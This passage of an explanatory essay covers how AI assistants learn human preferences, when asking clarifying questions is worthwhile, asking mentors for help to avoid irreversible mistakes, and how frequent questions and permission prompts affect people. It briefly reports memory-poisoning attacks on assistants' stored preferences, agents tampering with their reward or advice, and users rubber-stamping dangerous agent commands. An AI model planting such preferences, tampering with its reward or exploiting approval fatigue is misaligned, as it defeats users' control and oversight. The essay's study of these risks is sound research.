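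3. The same reversal works for the true pair. A person who pursues −R and gets everything backwards behaves exactly like the real one, and describing them takes about as long.

So a preference for simple explanations can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the exact strength of every bias. For instance, they point out that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

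This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest description of someone's behaviour may be an account of their real values and biases. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, since they have to include that description and add to it. But this doesn't resolve the third step, because nothing guarantees that the true pair is simpler than its reversal.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One example is the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that people choose better options more often and so rules out the person who gets everything backwards.

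A later essay, *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), describes how a few such assumptions might be enough. Researchers could label some examples of biases and preferences and add the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. An algorithm might then be able to interpret psychology papers and novels, and learn the rest from them. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the algorithm can only treat the psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict.

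Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker who wishes they could quit is doing something they don't approve of, and the mismatch is probably due to bias. The method would still need some assumptions, and it would miss any bias that affects actions and approval equally.

### What an agent can do about a poor fit

An agent that asks questions can start by learning how reliable the person is. It gives β, or the error rate, its own prior and updates it together with v. Contradictory answers then make the agent less sure of v instead of shifting its estimate back and forth.

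Repeating questions helps measure reliability, but it uses up the query budget quickly. If someone is wrong one time in five, their two answers to a repeated question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 18% for someone who is wrong one time in ten. After five repeated questions, the less reliable person still has a 15% chance of showing no contradictions, and the more reliable person a 37% chance. The agent will therefore need a good prior from other people. It should also leave some time between repetitions and change the order of the options, as Boerstler and colleagues did, or it may only measure the person's memory. If someone misunderstands a question in the same way each time, repeating it won't reveal the mistake.

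Letting people say "I don't know" keeps the agent from treating a random answer as a preference. The reply can also be very informative. If the person can't tell trips apart when their values differ by less than 5 dollars, "I don't know" in reply to the 32-dollar question places v between 27 and 37, a far narrower range than either yes or no would leave. But people may also say it because the question confuses them or because they refuse to trade one thing for the other. Separate replies for "about equal" and "I can't compare these" would help the agent tell the difference.

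The agent can also look for patterns that its model makes unlikely. In the halving example, the person said no five times in a row after the first mistake. If v had been between 32 and 64, the chance of this would have been 1 in 32. Asking whether they would pay 31 dollars would probably have exposed the problem. For the traveller who thinks one leg ahead, no combination of v and β gives the bus-then-taxi route a probability much above 25%. If they take it on five trips in a row, the model is almost certainly wrong.

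A more general test is to set aside some random questions and check how well the model predicts the answers. Questions chosen by an active method are less suitable because the method picks ones whose answers it can't predict. Ten random questions will reveal only serious problems. A model that should be right 80% of the time has a 3% chance of getting five or fewer right, so that result is a clear warning, but getting seven right is little evidence either way.

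The right response depends on why the answers do not fit. In the 2024 simulation paper, Keswani and colleagues suggest that if preferences are still settling, the agent could ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. If a weighted sum is too simple, they suggest letting features interact. Most of these fixes require the agent to know the cause, and giving recent answers more weight makes the problem worse if the person is getting tired.

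Asking about the person's reasons is often the easiest way to find the cause. An assistant that keeps seeing the bus-then-taxi route could ask whether the traveller knows that the train goes all the way to the airport. If they didn't know, the assistant has found a false belief and can disregard those trips when it estimates v. If they did know, they may dislike trains, and the model needs another feature.

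## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Asking a traveller whether they know about the direct train takes a little of their attention, and the effort is wasted if the assistant would book the same trip whatever they say. The *value of information* of a question is how much better the agent's decision is expected to be if it hears the answer first:

value of a question = E[ max over a of E[R(a) | answer] ] − max over a of E[R(a)]

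To decide whether to ask a question, the agent compares the reward it expects with and without the answer. If it asks, it can pick the action with the highest expected reward given the answer, so we average that reward over the answers it might get. We then subtract the expected reward of the best action it could take now. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than the burden the question puts on the person.

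### What a question about a taxi is worth

Suppose the assistant again knows only that v, the value of an hour, is somewhere between 0 and 64 dollars. It must choose between a bus and a taxi that costs 20 dollars more and saves an hour. The taxi gains the person v − 20 dollars, which is 12 dollars on average, so an assistant that acts without asking should choose the taxi. The taxi is the wrong choice for the 31% of travellers whose hour is worth less than 20 dollars, and they lose 10 dollars of value on average.

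The assistant could ask, "Is an hour worth more than 20 dollars to you?" We assume for now that the answer is accurate. The person says yes with probability 0.6875, and the taxi then gains them 22 dollars on average. If they say no, the assistant chooses the bus and they gain nothing. The expected gain is therefore 0.6875 × 22 = 15.125 dollars, which is 3.125 more than acting now. The question is worth asking only if the effort of reading and answering it is worth less than about 3 dollars to the person, or about six minutes for someone whose hour is worth 32 dollars.

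The assistant could also ask about other prices.

| "Is an hour worth more than this to you?" | Chance of yes | Information gain | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 84% | 0.63 bits | 2.34 dollars |
| 20 dollars | 69% | 0.90 bits | 3.13 dollars |
| 32 dollars | 50% | 1 bit | 2.00 dollars |
| 48 dollars | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0 |

The most informative question may not be the most useful one for the decision. The halving question at 32 dollars yields the most information but is worth only 2 dollars. If the person says no, the assistant takes the bus, but their hour could be worth anything from 0 to 32 dollars, and the bus is the wrong choice for some people in that range. The question at 48 dollars yields 0.81 bits but is worth nothing, because even after a "no" an hour is worth 24 dollars on average, so the assistant takes the taxi either way.

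An assistant that expects to make many decisions has more reason to learn v itself. If the same choice between taxi and bus comes up 50 times, the 20-dollar question is worth about 156 dollars, because one answer improves all 50 decisions. If the prices vary from trip to trip, the 32-dollar question may well become the better one.

A question is worth less if the person may answer it wrongly, and sometimes it is worth nothing. Suppose the person answers the 20-dollar question wrongly one time in five, whatever their hour is worth. An assistant that followed the answer would gain 11.48 dollars on average, less than the 12 dollars it gets by always taking the taxi. It would choose wrongly less often (20% of the time instead of 31%), but wrongly taking the bus costs 22 dollars on average, while wrongly taking the taxi costs only 10. The assistant does better to take the taxi even after a single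 "no", so it gains nothing by asking.

Two answers with independent errors would together be worth about $1.40, since two "no" answers are enough to justify choosing the bus. A greedy agent would miss this because the first question has no value on its own.

Assuming a fixed error rate underestimates the value of asking here. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, most mistakes come from people who value an hour at close to 20 dollars, and they lose little from the wrong choice. With β at 0.1 per dollar, the question is worth 1.26 dollars. If four hours and 80 dollars are at stake instead, it is worth 2.96 dollars.

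### Choosing without a prior

These calculations need probabilities for v, and an agent may have no good basis for them. It may only know that v lies between 0 and 64. *Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing without probabilities. For each action, the agent finds the most it could lose compared with the best action for a person with the same v, and it picks the action whose worst loss is smallest. Taking the taxi loses at most 20 dollars, which happens if the person's time is worth nothing. Taking the bus loses at most 44 dollars, which happens if an hour is worth 64. If the assistant must pick one of them, it takes the taxi.

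A simpler rule, *maximin*, picks the action with the best worst-case reward, but it works badly here. Whichever way the person travels, the worst case is that their time is worth 64 dollars an hour, so following maximin would mean paying 63 dollars to save one hour. Minimax regret avoids this because it also takes into account how much a person whose time is worth little would lose by taking the taxi.

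The rule also helps the assistant choose which question to ask. After the 20-dollar question, the assistant can't lose anything by making the wrong choice, but after the 32-dollar question it could still lose up to 12 dollars.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to decisions made over many steps. The agent starts with a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each state, and asks whether a particular reward is above some number. To choose which reward to ask about, it finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, then the rival policy and reward function that maximize that regret. It asks about a reward that is still very uncertain and that one of the two policies collects often. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects can't reduce the regret, however uncertain that reward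 is.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated, error-free answers. The agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and needed fewer than 100 to prove that its policy was optimal. At that point, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. An agent that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem, where the agent had to share computing resources between two servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, when the agent had asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards.

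With minimax regret, the agent can tell the person the most they could lose, but an extreme value of v counts as much as a common one. If one traveller in a million would pay 1,000 dollars to save an hour, an agent that includes this possibility will book almost any taxi. Regan and Boutilier also left noisy answers to future work, so in their method one wrong answer can exclude the true reward.

### Language models that count the cost of a question

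A language model can't list every possible meaning of a request, so it has to estimate the value of a question from a small sample of those meanings. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the mental effort it requires from the user. The usual alternative is to ask until the agent's confidence passes a threshold, which developers have to tune for each task. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the new method did about as well as, or better than, the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its largest lead, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions required a lot of effort from the user.

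Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a similar method, called REVOIR, which works as follows:

1. Propose several things the user might mean, and score how well each fits the conversation.
2. Write several possible questions, and simulate the user's answers under the different interpretations.
3. For each simulated answer, update the scores and estimate how good the best response would then be.
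4. Subtract the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, which depends on their length.
5. Ask the best question if this beats acting immediately. Otherwise, act.

One set of tests used ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two rival methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked very few questions, and their answers were substantially less correct as a result. Giving them more time to think didn't fix this, and above a low setting they hardly asked at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra time to improve their answers instead of checking whether they had understood the question.

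In the other tests, an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked, but this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that information obtained without penalty never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, since it can ignore the information. Questions in this test carried almost no penalty, so REVOIR must have asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

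The method also accounts for people's ability to correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the traveller can cancel the taxi before it leaves, and cancelling takes as much effort as answering a question. If the assistant asks, the traveller always makes that effort. If it books the taxi and tells them, they make it only 31% of the time. Booking first is therefore better if they notice the booking in time and checking it takes almost no effort. In one comparison on factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct the answers.

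Language models simulated all the users in these experiments. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but that agreement doesn't show whether real people would answer the agent's questions as it expects. REVOIR is also greedy, so it can miss combinations like the two answers about the taxi.

### When the answer may be wrong

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, consider an assistant that has remembered its user's preferences for weeks and then reads that the user, who used to like detailed explanations, now wants short summaries. The user may have changed their mind, or may want summaries only for certain meetings. They may be joking, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document that the assistant retrieved.

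Hossain and colleagues prove a simple condition for asking. Suppose the assistant has to decide whether such a change is genuine, and its best guess without asking would be wrong with probability e. If asking costs κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, then asking is better than any rule that doesn't ask whenever

κ + ε < e

For example, if the assistant would guess wrong 30% of the time and the user's reply would be wrong 5% of the time, asking lowers the chance of error by 25 percentage points. The assistant should therefore ask if the interruption is less bad than a 25% chance of error.

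This condition assumes that all errors are equally bad and can give the wrong result when they aren't. In the taxi example, the error rate without asking was 31% and the answer was wrong 20% of the time, so the condition favours asking whenever the burden of the question is less than that of 11 percentage points of error. But the question was worthless because the remaining errors were worse. A personal assistant faces the same problem, since wrongly ignoring a new allergy is much worse than wrongly keeping an old preference for long explanations.

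The system that Hossain and colleagues built asks when it is sufficiently uncertain about what to do with the new statement, rather than applying the condition directly. They set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. On simulated users, the system accepted 83.5% of genuine changes and 11.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 74.1% and 20.0% for a system that judged statements only by where they came from. Attackers who knew how Hossain and colleagues' system worked succeeded 24.7% of the time. These results are for the whole system, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed.

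### Several agents that share one person

A question may also take up the person's time when they are needed elsewhere, which a single agent can't see. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager with several agents, each handling a different purchase. Every agent lacks one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the detail or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. The manager is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and the time taken to answer.

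If an agent has nothing left to do but find the missing detail, it should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. The number depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. In one example, where each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting is up to 1.5, search once first if it is 3, and search three times first if it is 8.

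An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. It can do that work, such as comparing prices, while it waits for the manager to answer, whereas a search would take time away from it. In another example, one extra unit of work raised the chance that the manager had to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent behaved optimally in both cases. Letting agents withdraw questions also led the manager to answer more often, because asking early became less of a commitment, but it lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

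Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent, but its missing detail is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its detail probably isn't in the records. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C.

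Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and penalizes each question for the delay it causes. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its penalty was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced the penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules, including always asking and searching once before asking. Its advantage over a version that ignored the other tasks grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

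Wang and colleagues then ran the method with language model agents that read documents and chose suppliers. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from when they searched and asked. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2% less than the version that ignored other tasks. The model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%, but the result varied widely across the ten cases (standard deviation 27.2%). When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two versions had identical costs.

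The manager in these tests was a script that always gave the right answer. The agent in the model also can't act on its best guess and repair the result later, which is often the most sensible choice when mistakes do little harm.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A value-of-information calculation can handle high stakes. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a million dollars of damage, a question that would reveal the danger is worth up to 1,000 dollars. But the calculation fails when the agent doesn't know that the danger exists, because the agent then assigns the question no value and acts without asking.

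Learning by trial and error doesn't help either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time. The other leads to a *trap*, a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. In a second world, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by risking the trap, so no algorithm can do well in both worlds without help.

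Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities:

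chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so even tiny risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

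An agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot, in general, be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. If there are many situations and the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the next, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it.

It becomes possible under two conditions:

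- *Local generalisation*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
- *A learnable mentor*: the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies, and this set is simple enough for an agent to learn the right one if no mistake were catastrophic.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that predicted the wrong action. At all other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes that policy's action if the mentor has already taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

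Random queries ensure that the agent seldom differs from the mentor. Asking in unfamiliar situations ensures that, when the agent does differ, it takes an action the mentor has taken in a similar case, so the risk is small. Together, the two kinds of query make the total extra risk approach zero. The agent never needs to observe how dangerous an action was. This is realistic because people usually see only whether an accident happened.

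### Doing well as well as staying safe

An agent can avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by also requiring the agent to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. They compare the two from the same starting point, with each facing the consequences of its own actions. If the agent crashes a car in the first minute, the reward it loses as a result counts against it, even if it acts perfectly afterward.

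They prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, as the earlier model defines it, also earns nearly as much per step as the mentor. This is because "catastrophe" in that model can mean entering any set of states the mentor would have avoided. An agent that is safe under every such definition must visit much the same states as the mentor and mostly take the same actions there. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

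But they can approach it extremely slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on the share of steps with a query shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, the limit takes 100 million steps to fall to 1% when n is 1, and 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. These are worst-case figures, and an agent that starts with a record of past decisions could need far fewer queries. Still, Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem, and an agent that doesn't notice anything unusual won't ask, as with the tenth barrel.

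### Doing better than the adviser

The agents in these proofs can at best match their mentor. Kosoy instead assumes a "sane" adviser, which allows an agent to do better. A sane adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. An adviser who picks at random among safe actions could qualify.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one according to its current probabilities and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the adviser act and learns from what happens.

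As the agent plans further ahead, its average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero. The number of times it hands over control grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about 10 times as many handovers. This is far better than the rate for the mentor, but handovers also increase steeply with the number of hypotheses, and the true hypothesis must be among them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) notes that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also reports related results in which the same approach keeps an agent from tampering with its reward or the advice it gets.

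In that work, the agent knows the reward function from the start. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considered the harder case where only the adviser knows it. The agent doesn't know the environment either, and learns about both by watching what the adviser does when given control.

Suppose an agent has three actions and doesn't know which one leads to a trap, which earns nothing, and which earns a reward of 1. The adviser almost never chooses the trap and picks the rewarding action only slightly more often than the useless one, so the adviser earns about half of the possible reward. The agent hands over control for a while, sees which action the adviser takes most often, and then takes that action every time, earning nearly all of the possible reward. Over t steps, it hands over control on the order of t^(2/3) times, or roughly 10,000 times in a million steps if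 we ignore constant factors.

The guarantee requires the adviser's chance of choosing the trap to shrink faster than exp(−t^(2/3)) as the horizon t grows. For t = 1,000, this expression is already below 1 in 10⁴³. No human is that reliable, and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption unrealistically strong. The essay also covers advisers who only have beliefs about the environment. The agent then does about as well as possible, judged by those beliefs, so it inherits any errors in them.

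### Copying safe actions without learning values

An agent can learn to copy a mentor's safe actions without learning what the mentor values. The algorithms by Plaut and colleagues, for example, never observe or estimate a reward, and the agent would behave the same way whatever the reward function was. This makes the guarantee stronger, because it holds for every reward function that meets the conditions, but it also means the agent's success is no evidence that it knows which of these functions is the true one.

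For example, if a traveller always refuses connections under 40 minutes, an assistant that does the same can keep them from missing flights without knowing why they refuse. But as with the cancelled train, copying doesn't help with a choice the traveller has never faced, such as one between two safe trips where one takes an hour longer but costs 30 dollars less.

Even the agent in Kosoy's example with three actions learns only which action is best, not by how much. That is enough as long as the choice stays the same. To decide whether an hour is worth 30 dollars, the assistant still has to learn something about v.

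## What frequent questions do to the people asked

Methods that weigh a question's value against its burden mostly measure that burden by counting questions or assigning each one a fixed penalty. Neither accounts for the possibility that questions change how people check the agent's work, how carefully they answer later questions, or even what they want.

### The cost in attention

Suppose a shop's assistant can ask a customer only one question. It could ask them to confirm their only order, which it could have looked up, or to approve a replacement, which only they can decide. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, proposed a measure that tells these questions apart. A language model scores each question for readability, r, out of 20, and for how worthwhile it is to ask, s, out of 10. A question gets a high s only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply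 it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. The attention cost of a conversation is the sum over all its questions:

attention cost = Σ [1 + κ₁(1 − r/20) + κ₂(1 − s/10)]

Zhang and colleagues set both weights, κ₁ and κ₂, to 1, so each question carries a penalty of between 1 and 3 units. A clear, useful question (r = 16, s = 8) has a penalty of 1.4 units. An equally clear question that the user has already answered (s = 1) has a penalty of 2.1.

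To check the measure, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing the scores. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Most of this agreement was due to s. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgements barely better than chance, so pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions might judge differently.

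Zhang and colleagues then tested eight language models on customer service tasks in four domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Language models also played the users, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the tested models asked 2.84 questions per conversation. The table shows the results under a query budget, which the paper calls an interruption budget.

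| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes budgets look better than they are, because an agent that asks nothing still completes many tasks. Judging from the figures, such an agent scored about 35.5 points out of 100, compared with 49.4 for one with no limit. An agent limited to one question kept only about half of the gain from asking. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a budget of three makes sense for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit.

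Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16%. The models also differed greatly in how well they used their questions. In the telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't improve them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a *memory-guided review*. The agent keeps the user's request and replies word for word, along with a summary of what it has found. Before asking a question, it checks this memory and approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it. Under the same budgets, this lowered the demand on the user's attention by another 13% and the reward by less than one point. The review removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions and only 5% of the most worthwhile ones. Without the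 memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and the agent earned less reward for the same demand on the user's attention.

How much these savings matter depends on how forthcoming people are, which we can't learn from simulated users. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised the reward by 11.7 points when the simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

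### Feeling understood and checking less

Even a worthwhile question can have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before each recommendation and answered the other half straight away.

Each person received three recommendations of about 200 words, two of which failed to meet a stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. The faulty recommendation matched their answer but gave a delivery time of two weeks. People could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

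| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The effect on review time was moderate (d = −0.54, or about half a standard deviation), and the effect on overall acceptance was somewhat smaller (d = 0.38). People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant.

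People accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty, when the assistant asked questions. The gap in acceptance between the two kinds was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions didn't clearly make people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Accepting more correct recommendations may be a benefit, since the questions had helped the assistant match people's preferences, but the drawback is that they also accepted more mistakes.

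Most of the additional mistakes were in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the mistake (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed something and seen their answer reflected in the result, they consider it settled. Alternatively, people may read a paragraph less closely because it suits them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received.

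The people in this study didn't have to live with their choices, so they might check a real lease more carefully. Still, an assistant that has just asked about installation can predict where its user is least likely to look for errors. Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant itself run extra checks on those parts of the plan, or ask the user afterwards to compare the plan with their requirements.

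### Careless answers and automatic approvals

Long questioning can also make answers worse. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, randomised the order of questions in two- to three-hour interviews. Asking a question an hour later made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip it. Skipped items lowered the totals, so reported spending on food fell by 25%. An agent that treated these errors as random would confidently underestimate what people spend.

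Short comparison queries seem to cause much less trouble. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that errors and dropouts increase as the number of comparisons approaches 20, although this need not bias the estimates. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef buyers, gave each person 22 comparisons and cites earlier work that found no fatigue in five datasets. People may even learn to make finer distinctions as they answer. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses compared shift patterns 12 times. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they answered, while their views on pay and night work stayed about the same. The researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses were tiring or working out what they wanted, the same ambiguity as with the repeated questions about donor kidneys.

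Repeated interruptions during other work, however, may make people less responsive. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders that a medical records system showed to 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when the system introduced a new kind of reminder, acceptance didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that clinicians were reacting to volume and repetition, and not just getting used to reminders. The study compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain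 part of the result.

AI agents that ask permission before each action create the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

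Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But other evidence is consistent with these figures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative. For example, it might name a script to run without showing what the script would do to the user's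 files.

This matters for value learning because an agent can also learn from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Suppose people approve every harmless command. If they also approve 83% of dangerous ones, as the testers did early on, then by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by 1/0.83, or 1.2. After 50 requests, when they approve 95% of dangerous commands, it multiplies the odds by only 1.05. An agent that treats each approval as a deliberate choice will become very confident about preferences the person never expressed.

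### Questions that change the answer

Questions can change the values they are meant to measure, which we have ignored so far. People often have no exact value for an hour of their time until someone asks, and the question can influence the value they settle on. The best-known example is *anchoring*, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept for giving it up. It found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was stronger when the number wasn't random, and the price in an assistant's question isn't random either. Someone who hears "Would you pay 32 dollars to save an hour?" may reasonably take 32 dollars as a normal amount.

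Suppose an hour is worth 25 dollars to a person, and the first price they hear moves their valuation 30% of the way towards it. If the shift lasts, a halving search that starts at 32 dollars will end near 27, and one that starts at 10 will end near 20.50. The person's answers will be consistent with each other, so looking for contradictions won't reveal the problem. The assistant could detect it across many users by randomly varying the first price and checking whether higher first prices lead to higher estimates.

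Making a choice may also change preferences. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Critics pointed out that this could happen without any change in preferences, because the first ratings are imprecise and the choice may reveal which item the person liked better all along. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies designed to avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Active learning may be especially likely to cause such changes, because it tends to ask about options that the agent expects the person to find about equally good.

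Questions can also affect what people do afterwards. In one study of this *question-behaviour effect*, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. An effect of 0.24 would move an average person to about the 59th percentile of people who weren't asked. The effect was larger for behaviour that is easy or socially desirable.

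Better studies have found smaller effects. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials covering more than 100,000 people and found an effect of 0.06. The effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. A few questions about health habits therefore probably change behaviour very little on average.

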